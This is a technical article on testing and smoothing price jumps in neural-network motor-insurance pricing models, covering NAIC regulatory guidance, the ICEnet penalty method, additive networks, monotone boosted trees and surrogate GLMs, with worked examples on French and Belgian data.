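Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer has trained a network and held back three years of claims. The network predicts 25% more claims at a bonus-malus score of 100 than at 95, compared with steps of about 5% between other neighbouring scores. It also predicts 6% more claims for six-year-old cars than for five-year-old cars, then a fall at seven years.

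| | Score 95 to 100 | Vehicle age 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in the network's curve | +25% | +6% |
| Observed claims at the two values | 1,260 and 2,300 | 626 and 561 |
| Predicted claims with the factor held fixed | 1,400 and 2,000 | 620 and 550 |
| Adjusted jump, J | 1.28 | 1.01 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.19 to 1.37 | 0.90 to 1.13 |
| Expected direction | Up | Slightly down |
| J in each of the three years | 1.30, 1.23, 1.31 | 1.18, 0.88, 1.00 |
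| Training runs that show a rise | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The step at 100 passes. The interval excludes both a jump of zero and the ordinary 5% step, so the curve does steepen here. The French rules provide a reason that a customer could understand. Drivers at 100 include beginners and people whose much worse scores have just been reset after two claim-free years, while the group at 95 includes neither.

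Smoothing out this step would be unfair. If the insurer gave both scores the same relativity, drivers at 95 would pay about 16% more than their claims justify, and drivers at 100 would pay about 9% less.

The rise at vehicle age six is not justified. There are too few claims to confirm a 6% gap, and the held-back years show almost no jump on average. The jump's direction also changes from year to year and between training runs, and nobody has suggested why a car should become riskier at six and safer at seven. The confidence interval includes both a 6% rise and a 1% fall, so the jump could be real, but the insurer would have to justify it to a regulator and has no evidence to do so. The insurer could give ages five, six and seven similar relativities, or retrain the network with a penalty on roughness.

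Some jumps pass one part of the test and fail another. In the French data, the claims strongly support a jump between vehicle ages zero and one, but the predictions for many new cars varied widely across Richman and Wüthrich's 400 training runs. The insurer could defend charging owners of new cars a different price on average, but not the exact jump that a single run produces for a particular owner.

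Jumps that affect only some customers, such as the Belgian bump for young drivers with older cars, are harder to confirm. To test a jump for young drivers alone, the actuary can use only their claims. With 60 claims from them at each vehicle age, the observed gap would have to reach 43% to meet the 95% standard. It is often more practical to test a wider band of ages, or to give young drivers the same step as everyone else until there is more data.

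### No limit in per cent

The NAIC sets no numerical limit on the gap between adjacent relativities, and no state rule appears to set one either. The 5% in the NAIC's guidance on p-values refers to how easily chance could produce a result, not to the size of a price change. Strong evidence can make a 25% step acceptable, but even a 3% step is unacceptable without it.

The NAIC comes closest to a rule on shape in its advice on two other kinds of model. Regularized GLMs add a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero or another starting value. For one of them, the derivative lasso, the NAIC suggests checking whether the model groups enough neighbouring values to remove reversals between them. The bump at vehicle age six fits this description quite well, but the advice is about choosing the strength of a penalty, and it is at Level 4.

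Generalized additive models replace some of a GLM's coefficients with smooth curves. Reviewers check whether each curve has an intuitive shape and behaves sensibly where data are thin. They also use a "horizontal line test" to check whether a horizontal line fits inside the confidence band along the whole curve. If it does, the factor may not be measuring any real difference in risk. An actuary can apply this test to part of a network's curve, for example to see whether a horizontal line fits inside the band across the apparent bump at ages five to seven.

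An insurer can set its own threshold for closer inspection, such as a wrong-way change of more than 3%. This would help the actuary decide which jumps to investigate first, but a smaller change could still be unlawful.

### Which guidance applies to a neural network

The NAIC's original white paper concentrates on GLMs for private motor and home insurance. The NAIC has since added appendices for tree-based models, additive models and regularized GLMs, dated 2022, 2023 and 2024. The June 2025 reprint has no appendix for neural networks. The NAIC says reviewers should not use the additive and regularized appendices for other types of model, so a neural network's developer can borrow methods from those appendices but cannot cite them as the applicable guidance.

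The NAIC considers its best practices readily transferable to other models, but the elements in its appendix on generalized linear models (GLMs) may need substantial adaptation. That appendix lists neural networks among the model types an insurer might name in its filing. The insurer must then explain why a neural network suits its role in the rating plan, and the reviewer may review it differently from a GLM.

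Some elements are easy to adapt. Element B.4.j calls for five to ten sample records with the model's output, which a network can produce as easily as a GLM. Other elements, such as p-values for coefficients, don't apply to a network because its individual weights have no separate meaning. The 95% interval for the adjusted jump can serve the same purpose.

Under element C.7.g, regulators look for a way to calculate the premium a consumer would pay, ideally a spreadsheet or similar calculator if the model is complex. The NAIC notes that this could let regulators run their own sensitivity tests. This is more useful for a neural network than for a GLM, because regulators can read much of a GLM's behavior from its rating table, but with a network they need to change an input, such as vehicle age from five to six, and see how the premium changes. Since the calculator may reveal proprietary information,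 the insurer should settle how the state will keep it confidential.

A state can ask NAIC staff for a technical report on a model, according to the *Model Review Manual*, which the NAIC's actuarial task force adopted in 2025. The state remains responsible for deciding whether the rates comply with its law. The staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model or a rating variable, and they do not check for correlation with characteristics that the law forbids insurers to use.

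The NAIC has limited capacity for model reviews. It restricts them to the 20 largest insurance groups and to outside vendors operating in at least ten states, with possible exceptions such as a new modelling approach from a smaller company. Each state can normally have two initial reviews a month. A small insurer that files a neural network might qualify for the exception, or its filing might go to a state department with no actuary of its own. In June 2025 the manual's checklist of documents covered only GLMs, although the task force planned to add lists for other models. An insurer that files a network would do well to supply its ICE curves and test results before being asked.

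### The dispute over rational explanations

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that regulators have no legal basis for demanding intuitive explanations. The objection has some force, because the statute's wording does not obviously require a price difference to be intuitive if it matches a difference in expected cost. Accurate predictors can be surprising, and a regulator who rejects them for that reason may make low-risk customers pay too much.

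US actuarial standards offer some support for this view. Under the 2005 version of the Actuarial Standards Board's Standard of Practice No. 12, which covers risk classification, actuaries should choose characteristics that are related to expected outcomes. They can show this relationship through correlation with actual or reasonably anticipated experience, and do not have to establish cause and effect.

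The NAIC white paper says a rational explanation need not prove causation, which it calls neither practical nor expected. If the insurer has no explanation, "greater scrutiny may be appropriate", but rejection is not automatic. An explanation makes it less likely that a correlation is spurious, temporary or peculiar to one dataset. It also gives the regulator an answer for a consumer, legislator or journalist who challenges an approved price.

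The regulators have the better argument about small jumps. An insurer may have hundreds of thousands of records showing that vehicle age matters, but only a few hundred claims to support a rise at age six in particular. With so little evidence, the lack of a reason for the jump is a good ground for doubt. The objection to requiring a reason is much stronger for a jump that has passed the first four checks on new data. Rejecting such a jump only because it is puzzling would mean ignoring the cost evidence on which the statute depends. The insurer should document the evidence, keep looking for a cause and expect questions.

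The NAIC left some questions for possible future guidance, including causation versus correlation (with a reference to Standard No. 12) and when a rating variable becomes too granular. The second question bears directly on prices that change with each year of vehicle age.

Two other actuarial standards apply whichever side is right. Standard No. 25 covers credibility, which includes how much weight an actuary can give to 561 claims. Standard No. 56, on modelling, requires actuaries to assess whether a model meets its intended purpose, understand its limitations and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. A network can predict total claims well and still be unfit to set the price difference between two neighbouring vehicle ages, so an actuary who has tested only its overall accuracy has not checked whether it is fit to set individual customers' prices.

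### Missouri's proposal

In November 2026, Missouri proposed two rules on motor insurance rates. According to *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul* (Romero, 2026), insurers would need actuarial justification for all rates by 2028 and could no longer surcharge drivers for accidents that were not their fault. If the state adopts the first requirement, an insurer would need to justify a jump in price even if the regulator did not ask about it. The evidence needed for each relativity would depend on the requirement's wording and how the state applies it.

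The ban on surcharges does not depend on cost. Missouri already had a narrower rule of this kind. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Missouri Code of State Regulations* treats certain premium increases as unfairly discriminatory when the operator was not at fault for the claim. Even if a network correctly predicted more accidents for drivers with such claims, and the resulting jump passed all five checks, the insurer would still have to remove it. An actuary should find out which factors and surcharges a state forbids before testing any jump. The actuary should also check that the network cannot bring a forbidden surcharge back through another input, such as a total claim count that includes accidents the driver did not cause.

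## Training a neural network to respond smoothly

A neural network has no rating table to edit, so an insurer that finds an unjustified price jump has to change how the network is trained. In ICEnet, Richman and Wüthrich add two penalties to the deviance loss, one for rough ICE curves and one for curves that move in the wrong direction. Training then favours weights that predict claims well and keep both penalties low.

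### Whittaker–Henderson smoothing

The roughness penalty is much older than neural networks. Whittaker proposed it in 1922 for mortality tables, which jump from age to age when few people die at each age, and Henderson improved it in 1924. Biessy (2023), in *Revisiting Whittaker-Henderson Smoothing*, writes the method as a search for the smoothed rates θ that minimise

sum over u of w_u × (y_u − θ_u)² + λ × sum over u of (Δ^q θ_u)²

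Here y_u is the observed rate at age u, w_u is the weight of that observation, Δ^q is the difference of order q, and λ is the strength of the smoothing. The first sum grows as the smoothed rates move away from the data, and the second grows as the smoothed rates become irregular. If λ is zero, the smoothed table equals the raw one. With third differences and a very large λ, the table approaches the best-fitting quadratic curve.

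Each observation's weight should be the inverse of its variance. This is a form of credibility weighting, so the estimate for an age with thousands of deaths hardly moves, while the estimate for an age with five deaths mostly follows its neighbours. Smoothing also introduces bias, because it pulls every estimate towards its neighbours, even where the true rates differ.

An actuary can smooth a GLM's relativities in this way after fitting the model. A network has a separate curve for each policyholder, so ICEnet penalizes roughness during training. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) does the same for claims reserving, where insurers estimate how much they will still pay on past accidents. It points out that the usual smoothing methods do not measure how much fit the actuary gives up. With a penalty in the loss function, the actuary can train the network with and without it and compare the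 fit.

### ICEnet step by step

1. The actuary chooses the rating factors that need a smooth response and those that need a fixed direction. A factor can be on both lists.
2. For each chosen factor, the software copies every policy record once for each grid value, as in building an ICE curve.
3. The same network, with the same weights, predicts claims for the original record and all its copies.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the prediction error on the original record and the penalties on the curves.

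The copies have no claims of their own, so they add nothing to the prediction error. The network uses them only during training, so a quote needs only one run of the network.

For policyholder i, the loss is

loss(i) = D(i) + sum over j in S of λⱼ × Rᵢⱼ + sum over j in M of κⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

S is the set of smoothed factors, M (without subscripts) is the set of factors with a fixed direction, and the strengths λⱼ and κⱼ are zero or positive. Rᵢⱼ and Mᵢⱼ are the roughness and monotonicity scores from earlier, applied to policyholder i's ICE curve for factor j. Rᵢⱼ is the sum of the squared third differences, and Mᵢⱼ is the total size of the first differences that go the wrong way. Here both are calculated on predicted annual claim frequencies instead of relativities.

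D(i) is the Poisson deviance. If y is the number of claims and ŷ the predicted number for the time on cover,

D(i) = 2 × (ŷ − y + y × ln(y/ŷ))

and the last term is zero when there is no claim. For a half-year policy with a predicted frequency of 8% a year, ŷ is 0.04. The deviance is 0.08 if the driver has no claim and about 4.5 if the driver has one.

The monotonicity penalty applies only to steps in the wrong direction and is proportional to their size. The roughness penalty applies to irregularities in either direction and grows with the square of their size.

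### A false bump and a real step

Training uses no information about which jumps an actuary could defend. In an invented example, two curves are flat at a frequency of 0.08 except for one jump each, and the smoothness strength is 1. One jump is a 6% spike at vehicle age six, caused by chance. The other is a justified 25% rise between two neighbouring bonus-malus scores.

| | 6% spike | 25% step |
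|---|---|---|
| Roughness penalty with the jump | 0.00046 | 0.0024 |
| Penalty after smoothing | 0 (flat) | 0.0001 (a ramp over four grid steps) |
| Fit lost per year of cover at the affected values | 0.00028 | up to about 0.0011 |

The penalty applies to every record in the portfolio, since every record has a complete curve, but smoothing away a jump worsens the fit only for policies at the affected values. Smoothing away both jumps therefore lowers the total training loss, although one is noise and the other reflects a real difference in cost.

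The size of the step does not protect it, because the penalty and the lost fit both grow roughly with the square of the jump. The amount of data at the affected values does. With a strength of 0.01, each jump would survive if more than about 4% of the French records lay there. (These figures assume that training can change one part of the curve without disturbing the rest, which is only roughly true of a network.)

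The actuary should therefore first test whether the large jumps are justified, and exempt those that are. If 95 and 100 are neighbouring scores on the grid, exempting a step between them means leaving the three third differences that span both scores out of the smoothness penalty. The monotonicity penalty can stay, because the step is in the expected direction.

Richman and Wüthrich also mention penalising absolute differences instead of squared ones. The penalty would then grow in proportion to the jump, while the fit lost by smoothing the jump away would still grow with its square, so the network would be more likely to keep large real steps than small bumps. They did not test this version.

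### The French experiment

Richman and Wüthrich gave ICEnet the same layers as their unconstrained networks and trained and tested it on the same French records. They smoothed its response to five factors and required predicted frequency to rise with three of them.

| Factor | Grid values | Smoothness strength, λ | Monotonicity strength, κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver age | 83 | 10 | 0 |
| Vehicle age | 77 | 1 | 0 |
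| Bonus-malus score | 111 | 1 | 100 |
| Population density | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Vehicle power | 12 | 1 | 100 |

Each record therefore had 383 copies, making almost 234 million copies in total. One training run took about 12 minutes on a graphics processor, whereas the unconstrained network took 3 minutes on an ordinary processor. The R code comes with the journal article, but in March 2026 Burning Cost (2026), an unsigned practitioner blog, found no package that a pricing team could simply install.

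They trained each version ten times. The last column of the next table gives the loss after averaging the ten runs' predictions.

| Constraints | Average test loss | Standard deviation between runs | Test loss of averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2387 | 0.00035 | 0.2383 |
| Smoothness and monotonicity | 0.2388 | 0.00024 | 0.2385 |
| Smoothness only | 0.2388 | 0.00039 | 0.2385 |
| Monotonicity only | 0.2385 | 0.00014 | 0.2382 |

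Both constraints together raised the average loss by 0.0001, less than a third of the standard deviation between unconstrained runs. The difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.00013, so on this evidence the drop in accuracy is too small to distinguish from variation between random seeds.

Monotonicity alone lowered the average loss by 0.0002. Richman and Wüthrich conclude that such constraints can improve predictions on new data, and that smoothness causes the small decline. The first conclusion is plausible. Without constraints, the average loss was 0.0006 higher on the test data than on the training data, but with monotonicity it was only 0.0001 higher, so the constraint probably stopped the network from fitting some noise. However, the improvement is less than two standard errors and every comparison uses the same 2,644 test claims, so promising a gain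 on another portfolio would be unwise.

*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) reports test losses on the same split of 0.2545 for a model that predicts a single average frequency, 0.2410 for a GLM with 50 parameters and 0.2396 for a generalized additive model. The unconstrained network's loss is thus about 0.0023 lower than the GLM's, and the constraints reduced that advantage by about 4%.

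Some studies divide the total loss by years of exposure instead of the number of records. According to *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which uses the same French data, this multiplies test losses by 1.88511. ICEnet's loss of 0.2388 would become about 0.450, which could be mistaken for a worse result if compared with a loss calculated per record.

### What happened to the curves

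The constrained networks' partial dependence curves were much smoother for all five factors and appeared to rise everywhere they should. Their shapes also varied less from run to run, so a customer's price would depend less on the random seed.

The individual curves improved as well. Richman and Wüthrich calculated both scores for every test record under one unconstrained network and one ICEnet. The scores hardly changed for most records and fell sharply for a minority, so the penalties mainly affected the curves that needed correction. The two policyholders whose predicted frequency had fallen with density or vehicle power had rising curves under ICEnet. Some monotonicity scores for bonus-malus and density got slightly worse where ICEnet altered a curve that was already monotone.

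The constraints changed the bonus-malus curve most. It had risen almost vertically at the worst scores, and it became much flatter. Richman and Wüthrich attribute this to the very large roughness penalty on a near-vertical rise and to the small number of records at those scores, which do little to offset the smoothing.

The penalty uses raw frequencies, so a 6% bump at a frequency of 0.80 adds 100 times as much to it as a 6% bump at 0.08. The smoothing is therefore strongest for the drivers with the most predicted claims. If the steep rise was real, those drivers would pay too little after the smoothing and other customers would make up the difference. An insurer could avoid this by penalising differences in the logarithm of the prediction, so that equal percentage changes add the same amount to the penalty at every level. With either penalty, it should compare predicted and observed claims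 for the worst scores as a group.

### How strong the penalties should be

Richman and Wüthrich chose the strengths in the French experiment by trying different values until the curves looked acceptably smooth and monotone, without considering the effect on accuracy. Biessy notes that for many years actuaries also chose λ for mortality tables by looking at plots.

In a second experiment, Richman and Wüthrich trained a new ICEnet at each of eleven penalty strengths from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, using the same strength for every penalty. Each ICEnet started from the weights of the network that reproduced the average of the ten unconstrained runs. They calculated the validation loss below on training records they had set aside.

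| Strength | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network, no penalty | 0.23232 | 0.23829 |
| 0.00001 | 0.23276 | 0.23856 |
| 0.001 | 0.23243 | 0.23837 |
| 1 | 0.23236 | 0.23840 |
| 10 | 0.23332 | 0.23947 |
| 100 | 0.23484 | 0.24099 |
| 1,000 | 0.23684 | 0.24375 |
| 10,000 | 0.23965 | 0.24744 |
| 100,000 | 0.24212 | 0.25018 |

The test loss barely changes as the strength rises from 0.00001 to 1. It is lowest at 0.001, but the loss at 1 is only 0.00003 higher, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Above 1 the loss climbs steadily. At 10 the network is about as accurate as the additive model, and at 100 it has lost all its advantage over the GLM. At 100,000 it keeps only about a quarter of its original improvement over predicting the same frequency for everyone.

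At a strength of 1, the curves kept many features of the starting network's curves but were smoother and less extreme. At the highest strengths, the curves for bonus-malus, vehicle age and density became much flatter, while driver age and vehicle power still had a clear effect. Shrinking a factor's whole effect reduces every difference at once, so it is probably an easy solution for training to find, although the roughness formula also allows a quadratic curve, whose third differences are zero. If an insurer smooths too much, a bad claims record may hardly affect the price.

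Prediction error alone cannot determine the smoothing strength λ, because the error is almost the same across five orders of magnitude of λ. Biessy warns that cross-validation, which picks the λ with the lowest error on data left out of the fit, can severely under-smooth mortality tables. Biessy instead maximises a marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over all the curves that a given λ makes plausible. This works for a table of rates, but nobody appears to have adapted it to ICEnet.

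For a network, validation loss is more useful for setting an upper limit on the strength. The actuary can train several runs at each power of ten and reject any strength whose average loss exceeds the best by more than the usual variation between runs. In the French sweep, this would rule out strengths of 10 and above, since the validation loss rises by almost 0.001 between 1 and 10.

The insurer should use the curves to choose among the remaining penalty strengths. It might require that no more than 1% of customers face a premium rise of over 3% after a claim-free year, and choose the weakest penalty that achieves this, since a stronger one would only increase the risk of smoothing out justified steps. The actuary can also strengthen the penalty for one factor alone, as Richman and Wüthrich did for driver age. A test set not used in these decisions then gives a fair estimate of accuracy.

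A penalty strength λ chosen for one model does not carry over to another. A severity model predicts amounts such as €1,500, so its squared differences would be hundreds of millions of times larger than those of a model predicting frequencies near 0.08, and the same λ would flatten every curve. Penalising differences between the logarithms of predictions would also remove most of this problem.

### Forcing the wrong direction

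The 2024 journal version reports the same French losses as the 2023 preprint and adds a simulation. Richman and Wüthrich generated data from a known formula with eight inputs, in which the effect of the third input repeatedly rises and falls. They then trained a network with a heavy penalty on any fall.

The network produced a rising curve anyway. Its mean squared error on the test data was 1.134, compared with 1.029 for an unconstrained network. Random noise accounts for about 1.00 of both figures, so the avoidable error rose from roughly 0.03 to 0.13. In an insurance model, such a curve would look reasonable to anyone who did not check it against claims.

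An actuary therefore needs evidence that predictions should rise or fall with a factor before adding that constraint to the loss function. Richman and Wüthrich set no such constraint for driver age or vehicle age. The simulation also included an input with no effect on the outcome, and ICEnet's predictions still varied with it. Smoothing evens out a false effect but does not remove it, so the actuary should first decide which factors belong in the model.

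### A cheaper local version

Most of the 383 copies describe situations the policyholder will never be in, such as a new car at age 60. The local version of ICEnet copies each record at only five grid values per factor, the actual one and two on either side, which makes 25 copies for five factors. Training takes about 12 minutes without a graphics processor.

Richman and Wüthrich used stronger penalties here: 200 for monotonicity and for the smoothness of driver age, and 10 for the smoothness of the other factors. The average test loss over ten runs was 0.2386, and averaging the predictions lowered it to 0.2383, the same as for the unconstrained networks. The partial dependence curves were slightly less smooth than those of the full version. Most factors' scores improved, but those for bonus-malus and density did not.

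The failure on bonus-malus is a serious drawback because that score changes at almost every renewal. A narrow window may be part of the cause. If neighbouring grid values are one point apart, the window for a driver at 80 runs from 78 to 82, but the driver's score will move to 76 or 100 at the next renewal. Other drivers' windows cover those scores, but those drivers have different ages, cars and addresses. The window suits renewals much better for driver age and vehicle age, since it includes the next two years.

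An insurer could build the copies from the scores each driver can reach, plus a few beyond them. The penalties would then cover the price changes that customers see, and training would take a similar amount of computing. This is untested, and if the scores are unevenly spaced, the insurer would have to adjust the differences for the gaps between them.

### What a penalty cannot guarantee

Richman and Wüthrich state that ICEnet does not guarantee smoothness or monotonicity if the penalty strengths are badly chosen. The trained network can still include a small step in the wrong direction if that step improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. The penalties also cover only the training records and the chosen grid, and a new customer may have a combination of characteristics that no training record had.

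Two papers from 2026 address this problem outside motor insurance. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) covers catastrophe bonds, whose investors can lose money if a specified disaster happens. It penalises slopes with the wrong sign and averages the penalty over the whole range of possible inputs, because a curve that slopes the right way at every sampled point can still slope the wrong way between them. An average penalty of exactly zero would rule out any violation, but a computer has to estimate the average from a finite number of points.

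*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) trains a second network alongside the first to help enforce the constraint. In a monotonicity test with one input, it was the only method without a built-in guarantee that produced no violations on any random seed, but it lost more accuracy than the other methods that fully met the constraint. In another test, violations became more common with both this method and ordinary penalties as the number of inputs grew, because the points where training checked the constraint were further apart. A motor rating model has at least nine inputs, so it could have the same problem.

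An insurer that uses ICEnet should therefore score every customer's curve after training and after each refit, including the curves of customers who were not in the training data. If the property must always hold, the insurer needs a model that guarantees it. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, build smoothness and monotonicity into an additive network, which has a separate small network for each factor or pair of factors.

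The evidence for ICEnet still comes from only one simulation and the claim frequencies of one French portfolio, and no independent replication appears to have been published. When Richman and Wüthrich call the unconstrained networks' price changes unacceptable, they are making a commercial judgement. They did not measure how customers reacted or ask a regulator to review the rates.

The ICEnet paper leaves claim severity to future work, along with a comparison between ICEnet and a GLM that an actuary has smoothed by hand. Most pricing teams would want that comparison before adopting the method.

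## Choosing between a constrained network and a simpler model

Instead of training a network with penalties, an insurer could smooth an additive model, constrain a set of decision trees, build the expected direction into a network, or use a complex model only to design a rate table. These options differ in what they guarantee, how much accuracy they give up and what a reviewer can inspect.

### How much accuracy is at stake

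*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* compares models of increasing flexibility on the French motor data. The last column below shows each model's improvement over a single average frequency, as a share of the best model's improvement.

| Model | Interactions | Test loss | Share of best improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average frequency | None | 0.2545 | 0% |
| GLM | None | 0.2410 | 76% |
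| Additive model with smooth curves | None | 0.2396 | 84% |
| Plain network | Any number of factors | 0.2382 | 91% |
| Pairwise interaction network | Pairs only | 0.2374 | 96% |
| The same, averaged over ten runs | Pairs only | 0.2367 | 100% |

The pairwise network has one unit for each of the nine factors and one for each of the 36 pairs, and it adds their outputs. It predicts better than the plain network, which can combine any number of factors at once, so interactions among three or more factors seem unnecessary on this dataset.

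The same study added one pair of factors at a time to the additive model. Bonus-malus score with vehicle brand reduced the loss most, followed by bonus-malus score with region. Once the vehicle brand pair was in the model, the best addition was driver age with bonus-malus score. All three pairs include the bonus-malus score, which changes at renewal. An insurer that wants this extra accuracy must let the bonus-malus curve differ between customers, and must then manage many curves instead of one.

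### Smooth additive models and regularized GLMs

A generalized additive model adds up one curve per factor:

ln(μ) = β₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + …

Each s is usually a cubic spline, a chain of cubic pieces that join without a jump or a kink, and fitting penalises curvature. Without interactions, a reviewer can see the whole French model in nine curves. An ordinary spline can still move in the wrong direction, but the actuary can prevent this by requiring its coefficients to be in increasing order.

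For a regularized GLM, one useful penalty on price jumps is

λ × sum over k of |βₖ − βₖ₋₁|

where βₖ and βₖ₋₁ are the coefficients of neighbouring categories. If the claims give little support to a bump at vehicle age six, the penalty merges ages five, six and seven into one category. A well-supported step survives, although the penalty shrinks it somewhat, and the actuary can correct this by refitting the merged categories without the penalty. A rule that βₖ must be at least βₖ₋₁ guarantees the direction. The fitting problem has a single best loss, so the same data and penalty give the same prices whatever the random seed.

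Both models include only the interactions that an actuary adds. If the actuary adds none, their accuracy on the French data should be close to the additive model's 0.2396.

### An additive model made of networks

Laub and colleagues keep the additive form but learn each curve, or shape function, with its own small neural network. For claim frequency, their model is

ln(μ) = β + sum of sⱼ(xⱼ) + sum of hⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + ln(exposure)

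The exponential of sⱼ is a relativity that an actuary can plot as a line. Each hⱼₖ adjusts the price for a pair of factors, and a heatmap shows it completely. The model has no terms for three or more factors.

They chose the terms for the Belgian motor data in stages. First they trained ten models without interactions and dropped four factors whose curves were almost flat: type of cover, fleet membership, vehicle use and sex. That left seven factors and 21 possible pairs. They added each pair separately, measured the validation loss, and kept five. Three pair vehicle age with driver age, fuel or longitude, and the other two are vehicle power with longitude and latitude with longitude. Finally, they retrained all the chosen terms together.

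A pair term can absorb part of a single factor's effect, which would make the factor's own curve misleading. Laub and colleagues discourage this by penalising the average product of each factor's curve and the pair terms that include that factor.

**Monotonicity.** For a factor with a known direction, they replace the small network with a lattice, which is a row of adjustable values λ₀, λ₁, λ₂ and so on at evenly spaced points. Between two points the curve is a straight line:

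s(x) = (1 − γ) × λₐ + γ × λₐ₊₁

where γ is the fraction of the distance from point a to point a + 1. If each value is at least as high as the one before, the curve cannot fall anywhere. Training first adjusts the values to reduce the loss and then moves them to the nearest set that obeys this rule. The second step is itself iterative, so the insurer should check the finished values, which takes only nine comparisons for a ten-point lattice. An upper limit on each difference would also cap the price jump, though Laub and colleagues did not try this.

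A pair term that includes the factor must obey the same rule, so they use a grid of 64 values for such pairs. No pair in the final Belgian model includes the bonus-malus level, so everyone has the same bonus-malus relativities, as in a simple GLM.

**Smoothness.** Each curve also has a penalty based on its second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes:

ω × sum over i of |s(xᵢ₊₁) − 2s(xᵢ) + s(xᵢ₋₁)| ÷ h²

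Here h is the distance between neighbouring points and ω sets the strength of the penalty. Each factor had 1,000 points. A straight line has no penalty. Because s is on a logarithmic scale, the penalty avoids the extra smoothing that ICEnet applies to high-risk drivers.

The penalty covers only single-factor curves, because Laub and colleagues feared that more penalties would hurt accuracy. Premiums can therefore still jump with vehicle age, which is in three of the five pairs. Suppose the vehicle-age curve lowers the premium by 2% a year, but the pair term for vehicle age and fuel adds 5% for diesel cars at age six only. A diesel owner would pay about 3% more at age six than at five, then nearly 7% less at seven than at six. In Laub and colleagues' simulated data, the fitted pair terms were more jagged than the true ones. An insurer should therefore calculate ICE curves from the complete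 model, even though the insurer can read every part of it.

### The benchmark results

The next table gives the negative log-likelihood on test data, another measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

| Model | Simulated, low noise | Simulated, high noise | Belgian claim frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 2.64 | 5.17 | 0.3803 |
| Additive model with splines | 1.69 | 4.28 | 0.3840 |
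| Additive model with boosted trees | 1.80 | 4.45 | 0.3801 |
| Network that sets GLM coefficients for each policyholder | 2.10 | 4.72 | 0.3797 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.72 | 4.57 | 0.3798 |
| Plain network | 2.16 | 4.86 | 0.3795 |
| Additive network | 1.65 | 4.25 | 0.3788 |

The simulations favour additive models, because Laub and colleagues generated each set of 50,000 claims from two single-factor effects and three pairwise effects. The spline model comes close to the additive network on these data. Two of the ten inputs had no effect on the claims, and the selection procedure removed both.

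On the Belgian data, the additive network's loss is 0.0015 below the GLM's and 0.0007 below the plain network's. These results come from a single split of the data, and the comparison does not show how much they vary between training runs. The spline model also did worse than the simpler GLM, so the ranking may partly reflect the software or the choice of terms. The additive network may not be the best of the seven models, but there is no sign that its readable structure made it less accurate.

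### Fully connected networks with a built-in direction

An insurer can also guarantee the direction of a factor's effect without separating the factors. If the first-layer weights on the bonus-malus score and all the weights in later layers are zero or positive, and φ never decreases, then a worse score cannot lower any unit's output, so it cannot lower the prediction. The software can keep each of these weights positive by training a number v and using exp(v) as the weight.

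This guarantee covers every possible customer, including combinations that were not in the training data, and it holds after every refit. A penalty like ICEnet's does not guarantee either of these. But non-negative weights restrict the shapes a network can learn. With the usual φ, which replaces negative values with zero, the logarithm of the prediction can steepen as the score worsens but never level off. A bounded φ or a lattice avoids this restriction.

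None of these designs limits how steep the curve can be. They also don't help with vehicle age if the insurer has no good reason to expect its effect to go in a particular direction.

### Boosted trees and their steps

In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree adds the same amount for everyone in a group, so its contribution along one factor stays flat within a group and jumps where the next one begins. The sum of the trees therefore also changes in steps along that factor.

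To impose a direction, the software rejects any split on the bonus-malus score that would give worse scores a lower value. It then uses the midpoint between the two groups' values as a limit on later splits, which can't produce values above it on the better side or below it on the worse side. For every customer, each tree's value therefore never falls as the score worsens, and neither does the sum of the trees. The sum can still jump, as in this invented example of a driver with four claim-free years.

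| Score | Relativity | Premium | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | €600 | |
| 95 | 1.000 | €600 | 0% |
| 90 | 0.880 | €528 | −12.0% |
| 85 | 0.880 | €528 | 0% |
| 80 | 0.845 | €507 | −4.0% |

The price never moves the wrong way, so the monotonicity score is zero. The roughness score is 0.082, more than 3,000 times that of the smooth model from the earlier example, which ends at the same €507. This driver gets no price reduction for two of the four claim-free years. Using more trees with smaller corrections usually spreads the change over more scores, but it doesn't limit the size of any one step.

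An explainable boosting machine is an additive model built from such trees. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, describe how it divides each factor into bins, improves one factor's curve at a time in rotation, and then adds selected pairs of factors. The resulting curves are step functions, which they consider easy to read because each bin has one explicit value. They also consider the method good at capturing rare effects. In pricing, that sensitivity also means that a few unlucky claims in a bin with little data could produce a step. An actuary can find that step in the table and smooth it, which is much harder with a sum of deeper trees.

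### Designing a rate table with a complex model

An insurer can keep the complex model out of its prices altogether and use it to decide which categories and interactions a GLM should have. The result is called a surrogate GLM. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, automate the process:

1. Train the complex model, in their case gradient boosting, and calculate each factor's partial dependence.
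2. Group neighbouring values of a factor that have similar partial dependence.
3. Find the strongest interactions in the complex model and group their combinations in the same way.
4. Fit a GLM to the original claims, using these groups as its categories.

For a factor with k groups, the second step minimises

sum over q of w_q × (z_q − z̃_q)² + λ × log(k)

where z_q is the partial dependence at value q, z̃_q is its group's average and w_q is the share of policies with that value. A larger λ gives fewer groups, and a factor left with one group drops out. They choose λ by testing the finished GLM on claims left out of the fit.

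The finished GLM is easy to inspect. In the Norwegian example, policies with annual limits of 8,000, 12,000, 16,000, 20,000 and 30,000 kilometres have 47%, 54%, 60%, 72% and 82% of the predicted claims of a policy with no limit. Predicted claims therefore rise by 20% between the 16,000 and 20,000 limits. In the highest-risk region, one interaction lowers predictions by 8% for the three lowest limits, which makes the increase 30%. A reviewer can work this out with a calculator and ask for the evidence behind the interaction.

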